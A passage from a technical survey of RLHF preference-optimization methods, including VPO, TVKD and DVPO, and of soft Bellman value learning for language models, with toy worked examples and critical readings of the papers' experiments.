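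$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPO}}=-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)+s\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)\big].$$

The sum is the DPO loss. With $s=+1$, the added term lowers the probability of the calibration answers, and with $s=-1$ it raises it.

In the Canberra example, where $\beta=1$ and $\log Z=1.24$, calibrating on "It's Sydney" leaves the value at 1.24, because that answer's reward is already 0. Calibrating on "It's Canberra" subtracts 2 from every reward and gives a value of −0.76. The two values are the answers' log-ratios with the sign reversed, as the formula requires. The choice of calibration policy therefore determines which answers the added term acts on.

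Cen and colleagues also show that the pessimistic policy is the one that does best against the worst reward function, with a penalty on functions that fit the data badly. All of these reward functions give the calibration answers an average of zero, so none can give them a low average, and a cautious policy stays close to them. If the calibration answers are the preferred answers in the dataset, the added term also addresses a weakness of DPO. In Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, DPO could not distinguish a policy that always gives the preferred answer from one that mostly gives an unseen answer, whereas the added term favours the first policy.

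The optimistic version's loss keeps falling as the probability of a calibration answer approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum if the policy is unrestricted. The theory avoids this problem by bounding the rewards.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the value bonus has no effect. They write the reward as $\beta h_\pi$, without the partition function. Every such reward has $Z=1$, so its value is zero and the bonus disappears. The proof is correct for rewards written that way, but omitting the partition function is just one way of fixing the constant, and VPO fixes it differently. The proof does show that the whole difference between VPO and DPO comes from the calibration policy.

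### What the guarantees assume

For the online version, Cen and colleagues bound the regret, which is the policy's total shortfall from the best achievable objective over $T$ rounds of new labels. The bound grows in proportion to

$$e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, $C$ limits its size, and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between an answer's probabilities under the calibration policy and the reference model. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000, so the bound describes a rate of improvement and gives no useful number for a real training run.

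The offline bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs if the pairs cover the features on which good answers differ from others. Both theorems assume that the true reward is a linear function of known, fixed features, people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and training finds the exact minimum. They also require a calibration policy that doesn't depend on the training, and neither implies that VPO beats DPO.

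### VPO against DPO

The offline test used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Cen and colleagues paired the correct answer to each of 1,119 questions with three wrong ones. They then trained Flan-T5-XL and two Llama 2 chat models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, with VPO, DPO and IPO. They used the same pairs, prompts and number of steps for each method, and tuned each on a validation set. On 1,172 test questions, DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's held steady. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

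VPO had no extra data here, but its calibration answers were the correct answers, so the added term was ordinary supervised training on them. Because the models answered with a single letter, this term was the standard loss for a multiple-choice classifier. The result supports combining DPO with supervised training, which other methods already did. Testing whether pessimism helps in general would require a run with another calibration policy, such as the reference model.

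For the online version, Cen and colleagues first trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts. A slightly larger PaLM 2 model labelled the policy's new answers during training and also judged the results. After 5,000 steps, VPO with $\alpha=0.1$ won 45.0% of comparisons with online DPO, lost 40.7% and tied the rest. With $\alpha=0.01$ it won 44.7% and lost 41.0%.

VPO's lead over online DPO was nearly the same with $\alpha=0.01$ as with $\alpha=0.1$, though the bonus was one-tenth the size. The calibration answers were the rejected ones, which DPO already makes less likely. At the start of training, the bonus strengthens that effect by about 20% when $\alpha=0.1$ and 2% when $\alpha=0.01$. Its weight then shrinks with the inverse square root of the step count, to about one-seventieth of its starting size by the end. It is hard to see why such different bonuses would produce nearly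 the same gain. Unlike online DPO, VPO also reused data, drawing its calibration answers from a store of earlier labelled pairs. This may explain part of the lead of about 4 points, but the experiment did not test DPO with the same store. Chance or the shared judge may also have contributed.

The other online experiment started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral model. After one round of DPO on a quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts, the policy trained for three more rounds on new answers labelled by PairRM, a small ranking model.

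| Benchmark | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate (%) | DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| | VPO | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | DPO | 7.53 | 7.55 | 7.46 |
| | VPO | 7.50 | 7.62 | 7.61 |

VPO's best win rate is 14.5 points above the starting model's, but DPO's best is within 0.4 points of VPO's. By the last round, the two are level on AlpacaEval and VPO is 0.15 points ahead on MT-Bench. Even these small differences may not come from the loss, because Cen and colleagues took the DPO results from another paper and reported the better result from two ways of building VPO's training pairs. One way ranked a new answer against the two in the dataset, as the DPO runs had done, and the other ranked two new answers against each other.

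Li and colleagues ran both VPO and DPO themselves, with the same prompts, labelling model and three-round procedure. On held-out prompts, VPO's win rate against the starting model was 78.6% with a Mistral model, compared with 78.4% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 71.6% for VPO and 73.1% for DPO. VPO's average reward score was slightly lower than DPO's with both models. Li and colleagues had no incentive to make VPO perform as well as possible, because they were testing a competing bonus, three versions of which reached 79.7–81.0% on Mistral and 74.3–75.0% on Llama. Still, their comparison is the more controlled one, and it shows no consistent gain from VPO.

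Exploration may matter more when good answers are rare. Li and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems, after removing those that the starting model could solve within two attempts. With 16 attempts at each test problem, models trained with their bonus solved an average of 62–63% across three benchmarks, compared with 57% for models trained with DPO. They did not include VPO in this test. Cen and colleagues used a toy problem with ten possible answers, where the calibration policy was the reference model, as the theory allows. They did find the expected pattern there, as a suitable optimistic bonus made results slightly worse in the first 100 rounds and better afterwards. Their language-model experiments used rejected answers that changed with the policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

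### Potential-based reward shaping

TVKD relies on an older idea. Reinforcement learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end, so practitioners often add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. A badly chosen extra reward can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward is always safe. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and reward each step by the change in potential, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. (If later rewards count for less, the formula discounts $\Phi(s')$ too.)

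The Canberra example shows why this works even with misleading potentials. Let the potential be 1 for the empty answer, 0 after "It's", 3 after "Not", and 0 for every complete answer.

| Answer | Reward score | Extra reward, first token | Extra reward, second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Canberra | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| It's Sydney | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Not sure | 1 | +2 | −3 | 0 |

The next token removes the bonus for "Not". Every total is 1 below the reward score, so the ranking stays the same. The KL-regularised optimum also stays the same, because a constant shift cancels in the partition function.

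In general, the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All answers share the same starting potential, so only the potential at the end can change their ranking. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee can fail when episodes end in different states with different potentials, and that setting the potential to zero at the end restores it. If the complete answers above had potentials of 1, 1 and 4, their totals would be 2, 0 and 4, and "Not sure" would become the best answer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same condition, that any potential remaining at the end must not depend on the actions.

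### A teacher's value as the extra reward

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, use a large model's value as the potential for training a small one. They first train the large model, the teacher, with DPO. Following *From r to Q*, they treat its logits, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, as action values $Q_\phi$, and compute

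$$V_\phi(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The teacher processes each answer in the dataset once, and the student doesn't need to generate any text. However, DPO training doesn't determine $V_\phi$. Adding 5 to every logit at some position in the text raises $V_\phi$ by 5 but leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. The DPO loss depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't change either. $V_\phi$ may still contain useful information about an answer, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

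The student's loss subtracts the shaping rewards, with weight $\alpha$, from the log-ratios. When they are added up over each answer, everything cancels except the values at the end:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TVKD}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\alpha\big(V_\phi(x,y_w)-V_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Although the method starts with values at every token, the loss uses only one number from the teacher per pair. If the teacher's value is higher at the end of the preferred answer than at the end of the rejected one, the loss requires a larger margin between the two answers than DPO does.

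With enough data, TVKD finds the best policy for the reward $r(x,y)+\alpha V_\phi(x,y)$, rather than for DPO's reward $r(x,y)$. This may be a better target if the teacher is good. Kwon and colleagues claim that the shaping term leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged, because it depends only on the start and end states. But in text generation the end state is the complete answer, so the shaping term depends on every token. The guarantee would hold only if $V_\phi$ were zero for every complete answer, and the term would then cancel and leave plain DPO.

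### TVKD against DPO

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. The DPO and TVKD students started from the same model and used the same preference pairs, and the same reward model selected their checkpoints. GPT-4o mini graded the students' answers on MT-Bench and, on AlpacaEval, compared them with answers from a model trained with ADPA, a distillation method that compares the teacher before and after DPO.

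| Training pairs | Student | MT-Bench | Win rate against ADPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-MIX-7K | DPO | 3.70 | 47.0 |
| | ADPA | 3.73 | 50.0 |
| | TVKD | 3.97 | 52.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 3.77 | 44.5 |
| | ADPA | 3.57 | 50.0 |
| | TVKD | 3.98 | 54.9 |

TVKD's MT-Bench gains over DPO were smaller with other models: 0.01 for a 500-million-parameter student, 0.10 for Llama-3.2-1B with a Mistral teacher, and 0.11 for a 3-billion-parameter student. The comparison is also noisy. Llama-3.2-1B trained with plain DPO on the same pairs scored 3.28 on MT-Bench in the Mistral experiment and 3.70 in the main one. DPO uses no teacher, so the change of teacher can't explain this 0.42 gap, which is larger than any of TVKD's gains.

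After training on DPO-MIX-7K, TVKD scored an average of 6.1 points higher than DPO on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but 4.9 of those points came from TruthfulQA. The DPO student scored 0.6% on that test, while every other student scored between 27% and 30%, so an evaluation error seems likely. After training on HelpSteer2, TVKD's average lead was 0.1 points.

TVKD also learned from a teacher eight times the student's size, which DPO did not have. Comparisons with seven other distillation methods that used the same teacher partly control for this. None matched TVKD on MT-Bench, so access to the teacher is not enough by itself. It is less clear that the soft value is the useful part. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with the gap between the teacher's two highest next-token probabilities, a simple measure of confidence. This version scored 3.90 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.97 for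 the soft value, and won 48.8% of direct comparisons against the soft-value version.

In another check, the summed shaping term scored the preferred answer higher in only 25.8% of pairs. Log-probabilities did so in 19.6%, while random guessing would do so in 50%. If the term ranks most pairs incorrectly, it's hard to attribute TVKD's gains to a better estimate of human preference.

TVKD's results depended on the quality of the teacher. On HelpSteer2, it scored 3.98 on MT-Bench with a DPO-trained teacher and 3.73 with one that had only supervised fine-tuning, slightly below plain DPO's 3.77. The DPO-trained teacher learned from the same preference pairs as the student, so it added no new labels, but as a larger model it could learn more from them. Kwon and colleagues did not test a teacher of the student's size, so it is unclear whether the value term helps without a larger model. They acknowledge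 that a poor value estimate could make the student worse.

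## Training a value model first and freezing it

Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) gives values a larger role than VPO or TVKD does. A value network estimates how good each next token is, and the policy trains only on that estimate and a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues train this network before the policy and then freeze it, so it replaces both the reward model and the critic used in PPO. They call it a Global Value Model. They released the method in February 2025 and published a revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

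### The procedure

DVPO starts from complete answers with scores. The main experiments used UltraFeedback, which contains rated answers from several models. DVPO can also use datasets that record only which of two answers is better, by scoring the preferred answer +1 and the other −1. Huang and colleagues found that the two kinds of label gave comparable results.

With +1 and −1 labels, a value of 0.2 means a predicted 60% chance that the finished answer is the preferred one, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. These labels are crude because an excellent answer that loses to a slightly better one gets −1, the same as a terrible answer. By contrast, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on that pair would learn only that the winner should score higher than the loser.

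The value model is initialised from the fine-tuned language model and produces an estimate $Q_\phi(\tau,s,a)$ for every token. Besides the text so far and the next token, it receives $\tau$, a sample of the policy's answers, which may be to unrelated prompts. The sample is included because the value of an unfinished answer depends on which policy will finish it. Two policies that have written the same first half of a proof may have very different chances of completing it, and their other answers give some evidence of the difference.

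Training uses temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the estimate one token later. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_t+Q_{t+1}-Q_t)^2\big],$$

where $Q_t$ is the model's estimate for the token at position $t$, and $r_t$ is zero at every token except the last, which receives the answer's score. (The general formula multiplies the later estimate by a discount factor, which is 1 here.) At the last token there is no later estimate, so the target is the score itself.

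Once the value model is frozen, the policy writes answers to about 10,000 prompts held back from the earlier stages. The value model assigns a number to each token of these answers, and DVPO puts that number into PPO's clipped objective in place of the advantage:

$$\hat A_t=Q_\phi(\tau,s_t,a_t).$$

DVPO is therefore still a policy-gradient method. Like PPO, it samples answers from the current policy and raises or lowers the probability of each token. The value model does not select tokens and can be discarded after training. The policy learns on-policy, but the value model was trained on answers that other models wrote earlier. DVPO keeps the policy, the value model and a reference model for the KL penalty in memory, one fewer model than PPO, and updates only the policy.

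### Temporal-difference targets for a four-token answer

Suppose the dataset contains the answer "The capital is Canberra" with a score of 2, and each word is one token. A partly trained value model gives the estimates in the third column.

| Token | Reward | Current estimate | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| capital | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| is | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
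| Canberra | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Each target is the token's reward plus the current estimate for the token below it. Only the target for "Canberra" comes from the data. The others rely on the model's own estimates, which improve as the score moves back through the answer. If the estimates were stored separately in a table and all started at zero, the first pass would change only the last one, and the score would take four passes to reach "The". A neural network spreads the information faster because its estimates share weights.

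If a second answer, "The capital is Sydney", is added with a score of 0, and the two answers are equally common, the estimates settle at 2 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" and 1 for each of the three shared tokens. The value model's estimates therefore change only at the last token, where the answers differ, even though the labels gave only one score per answer.

This worked because the answers share their first three tokens. Real answers to the same prompt usually diverge within a few words, and after that each unfinished text appears in the dataset once, with one score. The value model then has to generalise from other prompts to distinguish a bad token from a harmless one in a bad answer.

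The targets also use the token that came next in the data rather than the best token available. The estimates therefore give the expected return if the dataset's models continued the answer. They are ordinary action values rather than soft values, so they don't account for the KL penalty.

### Is the critic redundant?

Huang and colleagues argue that PPO is needlessly indirect when the preference data are fixed. The reward model learns from the data and the critic learns from the reward model, so the critic cannot gain any information about human preferences that the data did not already contain. They therefore consider training a reward model and then a critic "informationally equivalent" to training a value model on the same data.

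A reward model adds no information about preferences beyond what is in the dataset, but it can score any number of new answers. PPO's critic can therefore train on answers the policy has just written, and so learn about the policy as well as about preferences. A value model that is trained first and then frozen learns only from the answers in the dataset.

Huang and colleagues reply that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on the policy, because an answer is equally good whoever wrote it. This is true of finished answers, but the value of an unfinished answer depends on the policy that will complete it. As Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bringing Value Models Back*, a value function is defined for a particular policy, while a reward function is not. Suppose an answer begins "The capital is", and the reward is 2 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. The value at that point is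 1 for a policy that chooses between them by coin toss and 1.8 for a policy that picks Canberra 90% of the time. The two values would agree only once the answer was finished.

In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues described a "functional equivalence of reward and value models". In the 2026 version, they replaced this with the more careful claim of informational equivalence, and added that rewards and values are not identical.

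### What the lemma proves

A lemma meant to make the claim precise compares two policy gradients, one computed with values derived from a reward model and the other with values from a pretrained value model. It assumes that the reward model's error is at most $\epsilon_R$ on the dataset, that both sets of values lie within $\epsilon_Q$ of the current policy's true action values, and that no new rewards arrive. The difference between the gradients then shrinks to zero as $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ do.

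The core of the argument is short. If two estimates each lie within $\epsilon_Q$ of the same number, they lie within $2\epsilon_Q$ of each other. Both gradients subtract the same baseline, which cancels, so

$$\big\|\nabla J_{\text{reward}}-\nabla J_{\text{value}}\big\|\;\le\;2\epsilon_Q\;\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big\|,$$

provided the error bound holds on the text over which the gradient averages.

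This inequality holds regardless of where the value estimates came from, so the lemma shows that accurate value models are interchangeable. It assumes that a value model trained on a fixed preference dataset will be accurate, which is the hard part. The corollary that DVPO keeps PPO's guarantee of steady improvement makes the same assumption, because it holds only if the value model's error is bounded.

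Shan and colleagues tested how accurately critics can learn values with the policy frozen. They used Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics to predict its chance of solving a mathematics problem from a partial solution. To estimate the true values, they had the policy finish each partial solution several times and averaged the results. The critics ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and the error varied sharply from seed to seed. When choosing the better of two possible next segments of a solution, a conventional critic was right 60.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

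These critics produced each value in a single pass, as DVPO's value model does. A critic that wrote out its reasoning before giving a score did better on the same choice, at 71.1%, and did improve with size. The rating of a chat answer may be easier to predict than the correctness of a mathematics answer, since a chat answer's tone and competence often show early. But there is no reason to assume that $\epsilon_Q$ is small.

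### When the policy moves away from the data

The lemma's error bounds apply to the dataset, but the gradient averages over text the current policy generates. The bounds are therefore useful only if the dataset covers that text. UltraFeedback's answers came from other models, so the value model could be accurate on all of them and still be inaccurate on the policy's own phrasing.

PPO has a version of this problem too, because its reward model is also fixed and trained on old answers. But PPO also has a critic that is updated as the policy changes. DVPO has no such critic, and relies on the variety of models in the dataset and on the KL penalty so that the policy's answers stay similar to those the value model was trained on.

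Even on text that the dataset covers well, the right values change as the policy improves. In the earlier two-token Canberra example, the openings "It's" and "Not" both have a value of 1 under the reference model. Once the policy has learned to write "Canberra" after "It's" 88% of the time, the value of "It's" rises to 1.76. A critic trained on the new answers would learn this new value, but a value model frozen before policy training still gives both openings the same value.

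With $\beta=1$ and the KL penalty applied to each token separately, a policy trained on those frozen values would learn to prefer Canberra to Sydney but would still open with "It's" only half the time. It would answer "It's Canberra" 44% of the time, compared with 53% at the true optimum. DVPO without conditioning performs one round of policy improvement, whereas an actor-critic method performs many. One round may provide most of the improvement needed. In this example, it closes about 90% of the gap between the reference model and the optimum on the KL-regularised objective.

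DVPO addresses this by conditioning the value model on $\tau$. If the model receives recent answers from the policy, it can in principle recognise a better policy and raise its estimates without retraining. How well this works depends on how much a few answers reveal about the policy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *$V_0$* that DVPO may fail to distinguish policies whose answers begin in similar ways, which is likely for two stages of the same training run.

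Zhang and colleagues' own value model takes results as input instead of prose, in the form of a list of 256 earlier prompts, each with a record of whether the policy succeeded. They tested it on checkpoints from three training runs with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Given one prompt and two checkpoints from the same run, the value model correctly identified the more successful checkpoint in 88–96% of cases, compared with 55–68% for a conventional critic updated at every step, as in PPO. On prompts that neither was trained on, the value model was correct in 80–90% of cases and the critic in 30–51%.

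So a value model can follow a changing policy without new training, and a critic that trains continuously can follow it badly. This supports Huang and colleagues' complaint about PPO, but gives weaker support to DVPO. Zhang and colleagues' model was trained on hundreds of checkpoints, had access to scores as well as text, and predicted only the success rate for a whole prompt. DVPO has to estimate the value of every token, from samples that may not include scores.

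Shan and colleagues also gave their trained critic the policy's size and recent average reward in a prompt, and instructed the critic to infer the policy's ability from the partial solution. This lowered the critic's mean squared error from 0.058 to 0.051. GPT-5, given the same prompt but no training on this policy, had an error of 0.129. Most of the trained critic's accuracy therefore came from training on what the policy went on to do, rather than from the description.

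In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues left improving the accuracy of the value model's predictions to future work. One way would be to refresh the frozen model periodically on the policy's latest answers, which would help with both coverage and changing values. The refresh would need scores for those answers, and a reward model is the obvious source. The more often the refresh happens, the closer DVPO comes to PPO with a slow critic. VC-PPO, a PPO variant that Shan and colleagues used as a baseline, also falls between DVPO and PPO, because it pretrains the critic and then continues to update it.

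### Using the action value as the advantage

In the lemma, the advantage is the action value minus a baseline that depends on the text so far, but DVPO's update uses the action value alone. For a plain policy gradient, omitting the baseline can greatly affect the noise in the gradient estimates, but it doesn't change their average, because the baseline's contribution sums to zero over all possible next tokens.

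Suppose a policy has written "The capital is" and chooses "Canberra" or "Sydney" with equal probability. Its only parameter is the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney". Sampling "Canberra" contributes 0.5 times its advantage to the gradient, and sampling "Sydney" contributes −0.5 times its advantage.

| Advantage used | Gradient if "Canberra" | Gradient if "Sydney" | Average | Standard deviation |
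|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value minus baseline (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Action value (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action value with 10 added to every score (12, 10) | 6 | −5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

With the baseline, either sample gives the right update. Without it, the update is right only on average, and adding a constant to every score makes it far noisier even though the preferences stay the same. Unlike all-positive scores, labels of +1 and −1 limit this noise because they average zero. Standardising the advantages across each batch, a common step in PPO code, would remove a constant shared by all prompts but leave the score differences between easy and hard prompts.

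Clipping adds another problem because the sign of the advantage determines whether PPO's upper or lower limit applies. If every action value is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled token, including poor ones, until the limit takes effect. With clipping, the baseline's contribution no longer cancels exactly, so the proof does not apply to the update DVPO uses.

There is also a difference in what happens when the values are wrong. Suppose PPO's critic predicts 3 after "The capital is", when the true value is 1. If the advantage is the final reward score minus this prediction, it is −1 for "Canberra" and −3 for "Sydney". Both are too low, but the gap of 2 is still correct, so the average gradient is too. Shan and colleagues stress this property: a value used as a baseline leaves the objective unchanged on average, which makes training robust to an imperfect critic.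 (PPO often relies on the critic for more than a baseline, because generalized advantage estimation mixes in its later predictions, and then some of the error does get through.)

DVPO has no such protection. If the frozen model gives "Canberra" 0.5 and "Sydney" 1.5, the policy learns to write "Sydney", and no final reward score corrects it. This makes the frozen model more like a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer, than a critic. Shan and colleagues describe process reward models as static evaluators that a policy can easily learn to exploit, and DVPO's frozen model may have the same weakness.

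Other methods train the value model separately from the policy without making this substitution. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), a successor to Zhang and colleagues' model, uses the pretrained value model as a prior for the baseline, so the update is still based on sampled answers and their rewards. *DAPO* (Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization), which is designed for reasoning problems, trains the critic independently of the policy and updates the policy offline using an advantage for each reasoning step.

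### How accurate is the frozen value model?

In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues tested a value model based on Mistral-7B-Instruct by counting how often it rated the better answer higher in held-out pairs. The model gives a value for every token, so they tried seven ways of summarising an answer's values. The average over all tokens ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing. The 1st percentile, which is roughly the lowest values in an answer, ranked only 56.0% correctly, the worst result of the seven. If the model could reliably find where an answer goes wrong, very low values should be a good indicator of a worse answer. The result suggests that the model is better at recognising good answers than at locating errors, though the test covered only one model and one dataset.

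The 2026 version adds comparisons with PPO's critic and with a scalar reward model trained on the same data, using held-out answers and benchmarks such as RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The critic is at a disadvantage in such a test because it is trained on one policy's answers to predict how that policy's answers will turn out. It could do this well and still rank other models' answers poorly.

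The reward model is a harder baseline to match because it is designed to rank finished answers. If the value model ranked them equally well, that would support the part of the equivalence claim that says training on values keeps roughly as much information about preferences as training on rewards.

None of these tests measures accuracy on unfinished answers from the current policy, which the lemma requires. Measuring it would mean letting the policy finish each partial answer many times, as Shan and colleagues did. DVPO's policies matched or slightly beat PPO's on chat benchmarks, which is indirect evidence that the values were at least good enough to train on.

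The 2025 version also reports values for individual tokens in answers to a test question, "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" In the correct answer, which denied that Beijing is an island, the value model gave "not" a value of 0.21. In the wrong answer, it gave "is" −0.62 and "an" −0.48. Huang and colleagues interpret these values as the importance or correctness of each token. But an action value is a forecast of the final score, so a token's contribution is the change in value from the previous token. By that measure, "an" improved the wrong answer by 0.14, even though it only continued the mistake.

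In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues compared their Mistral policy with DPO and with ReMax, a critic-free method for which they used an already released model. The 2026 version adds GRPO to the comparison and Llama 3 8B as a second instruction-tuned model, and uses the scalar reward model to supervise all the competing methods.

The earlier Mistral experiment also depended on a reward model. UltraRM, an existing 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored the answers used to train the 7-billion-parameter value model. DVPO does not need a reward model while the policy trains, but in that experiment much of the value model's information about preferences came from UltraRM.

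## Learning the value of unfinished answers with Bellman equations

DVPO's frozen model predicts the score an unfinished answer will get if the models that generated its training data complete it, and these predictions go out of date as the policy improves. A soft value instead assumes that the optimal policy will complete the answer. It depends only on the reference model and the reward scores, so it doesn't change during training. The methods below use Bellman equations to estimate soft values or approximations to them. Most of their tests are in mathematics, where a program can replace the reward model by checking the final answer.

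### The soft Bellman equation for text

In many reinforcement learning problems, one action can have several outcomes. A robot may slip, for example, so its Bellman equation has to average over where it might end up. Text has no such uncertainty. If $s_t$ is the text so far and the policy picks the token $a_t$, the next state $s_{t+1}$ is just $s_t$ with $a_t$ added. The soft action value is therefore

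$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1}).$$

As in DVPO's loss, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, which earns the answer's reward score $R$. A complete answer can earn nothing more, so its value here is zero. (The Canberra table counted the score as the value of the complete answer instead, which gives the same results.)

The optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. Let $h_t$ be the policy's log-ratio for the token at position $t$. Taking logarithms gives the soft Bellman equation:

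$$V(s_t)=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-\beta h_t.$$

For the optimal policy and value function, the value before a token equals the reward for the token, plus the value after it, minus a penalty for changing its probability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) extends an older proof of the converse to this setting, showing that a policy and a value function must be optimal if they satisfy the equation for every prefix and every next token. A method can therefore train both by reducing how much they violate the equation.

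Adding up the equation from position $t$ to the end of the answer, at position $T$, cancels the values in between:

$$V(s_t)=R-\beta\,(h_t+h_{t+1}+\dots+h_T).$$

At the first token, this is the equation that DPO, VCB and DRO start from, because the soft value of the prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Those methods use it once per answer, but applying it at every token could assign credit or blame to individual tokens.

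### What DPO's logits contain

A language model turns its logits into next-token probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that the optimal policy has the same form. They add $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the action value and call the result $Q^*$, which gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^*(s,a')/\beta}}.$$

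So the logits of a DPO-trained model, multiplied by $\beta$, can be read as action values. The paper also proves that every reward function has exactly one set of optimal action values, and that every such set corresponds to exactly one reward function. Any language model's logits are therefore optimal action values for some reward function, even before preference training. DPO finds a reward function that fits the preferences.

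DPO still can't recover which tokens people liked. Suppose one reader judges "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney" only by the last word, giving 2 points and 0 points. Another reader gives 1 point for opening with "It's", then adds 1 for "Canberra" or subtracts 1 for "Sydney". Their totals are the same, so they make the same choices and no set of comparisons can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that token rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

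The optimal log-ratios are also the same for both readers. They measure how much the policy should raise each token's probability, which is all that training needs. How closely DPO approaches them still depends on the data.

The paper's direct evidence on credit assignment consists of examples. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words. This is encouraging, but planted factual errors are probably easier to locate than a flaw in an argument.

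Another experiment tested whether the DPO-trained model's likelihoods could guide a search. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. With five beams, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests that a wider search exploits errors in the implied values.

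### Two prefixes and two kinds of value

Suppose an answer can begin with prefix A or prefix B, which are equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta=0.25$. If the reference model continues from A, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it continues from B, the reward is always 0.6.

| Prefix | Average value | Soft value | Chosen by the optimal policy | Chosen when weighting by average values |
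|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.83 | 72% | 40% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 28% | 60% |

The soft value of A is $0.25\log(0.5e^{4}+0.5e^{0})=0.83$. B is better on average only if the policy keeps choosing between A's two endings with equal probability. The optimal policy chooses the good ending 98% of the time, so under that policy A is worth more than B, even after the KL penalty.

The last two columns show each prefix's reference probability multiplied by its exponentiated value, using soft values in one and average values in the other. A policy that uses average values throughout still finds the good ending after A, because the endings are complete answers and the two kinds of value are equal for complete answers. However, it chooses A too rarely. It scores 0.69 on the KL-regularised objective, compared with 0.74 for the optimal policy and 0.55 for the reference model.

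A stronger KL penalty reduces the difference between average and soft values. At $\beta=2$, the penalty for moving away from the coin toss is so large that the soft value of A is only 0.56, and B becomes the better choice.

### Q♯: guiding a fixed model with soft values

Value-guided decoding uses a separate value network to adjust a language model's next-token probabilities without changing the model's weights. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*Q♯*, 2025) criticise two earlier methods of this kind, Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling, for using the reference model's average values. Using these averages doesn't maximise the KL-regularised objective, as the two-prefix example shows.

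The paper's example is more extreme. One branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The average values are 0.1 and 0.05, so as the KL penalty approaches zero, average-value guidance always takes the first branch and earns 0.1. The optimal policy takes the second branch and reaches the ending that earns 1.

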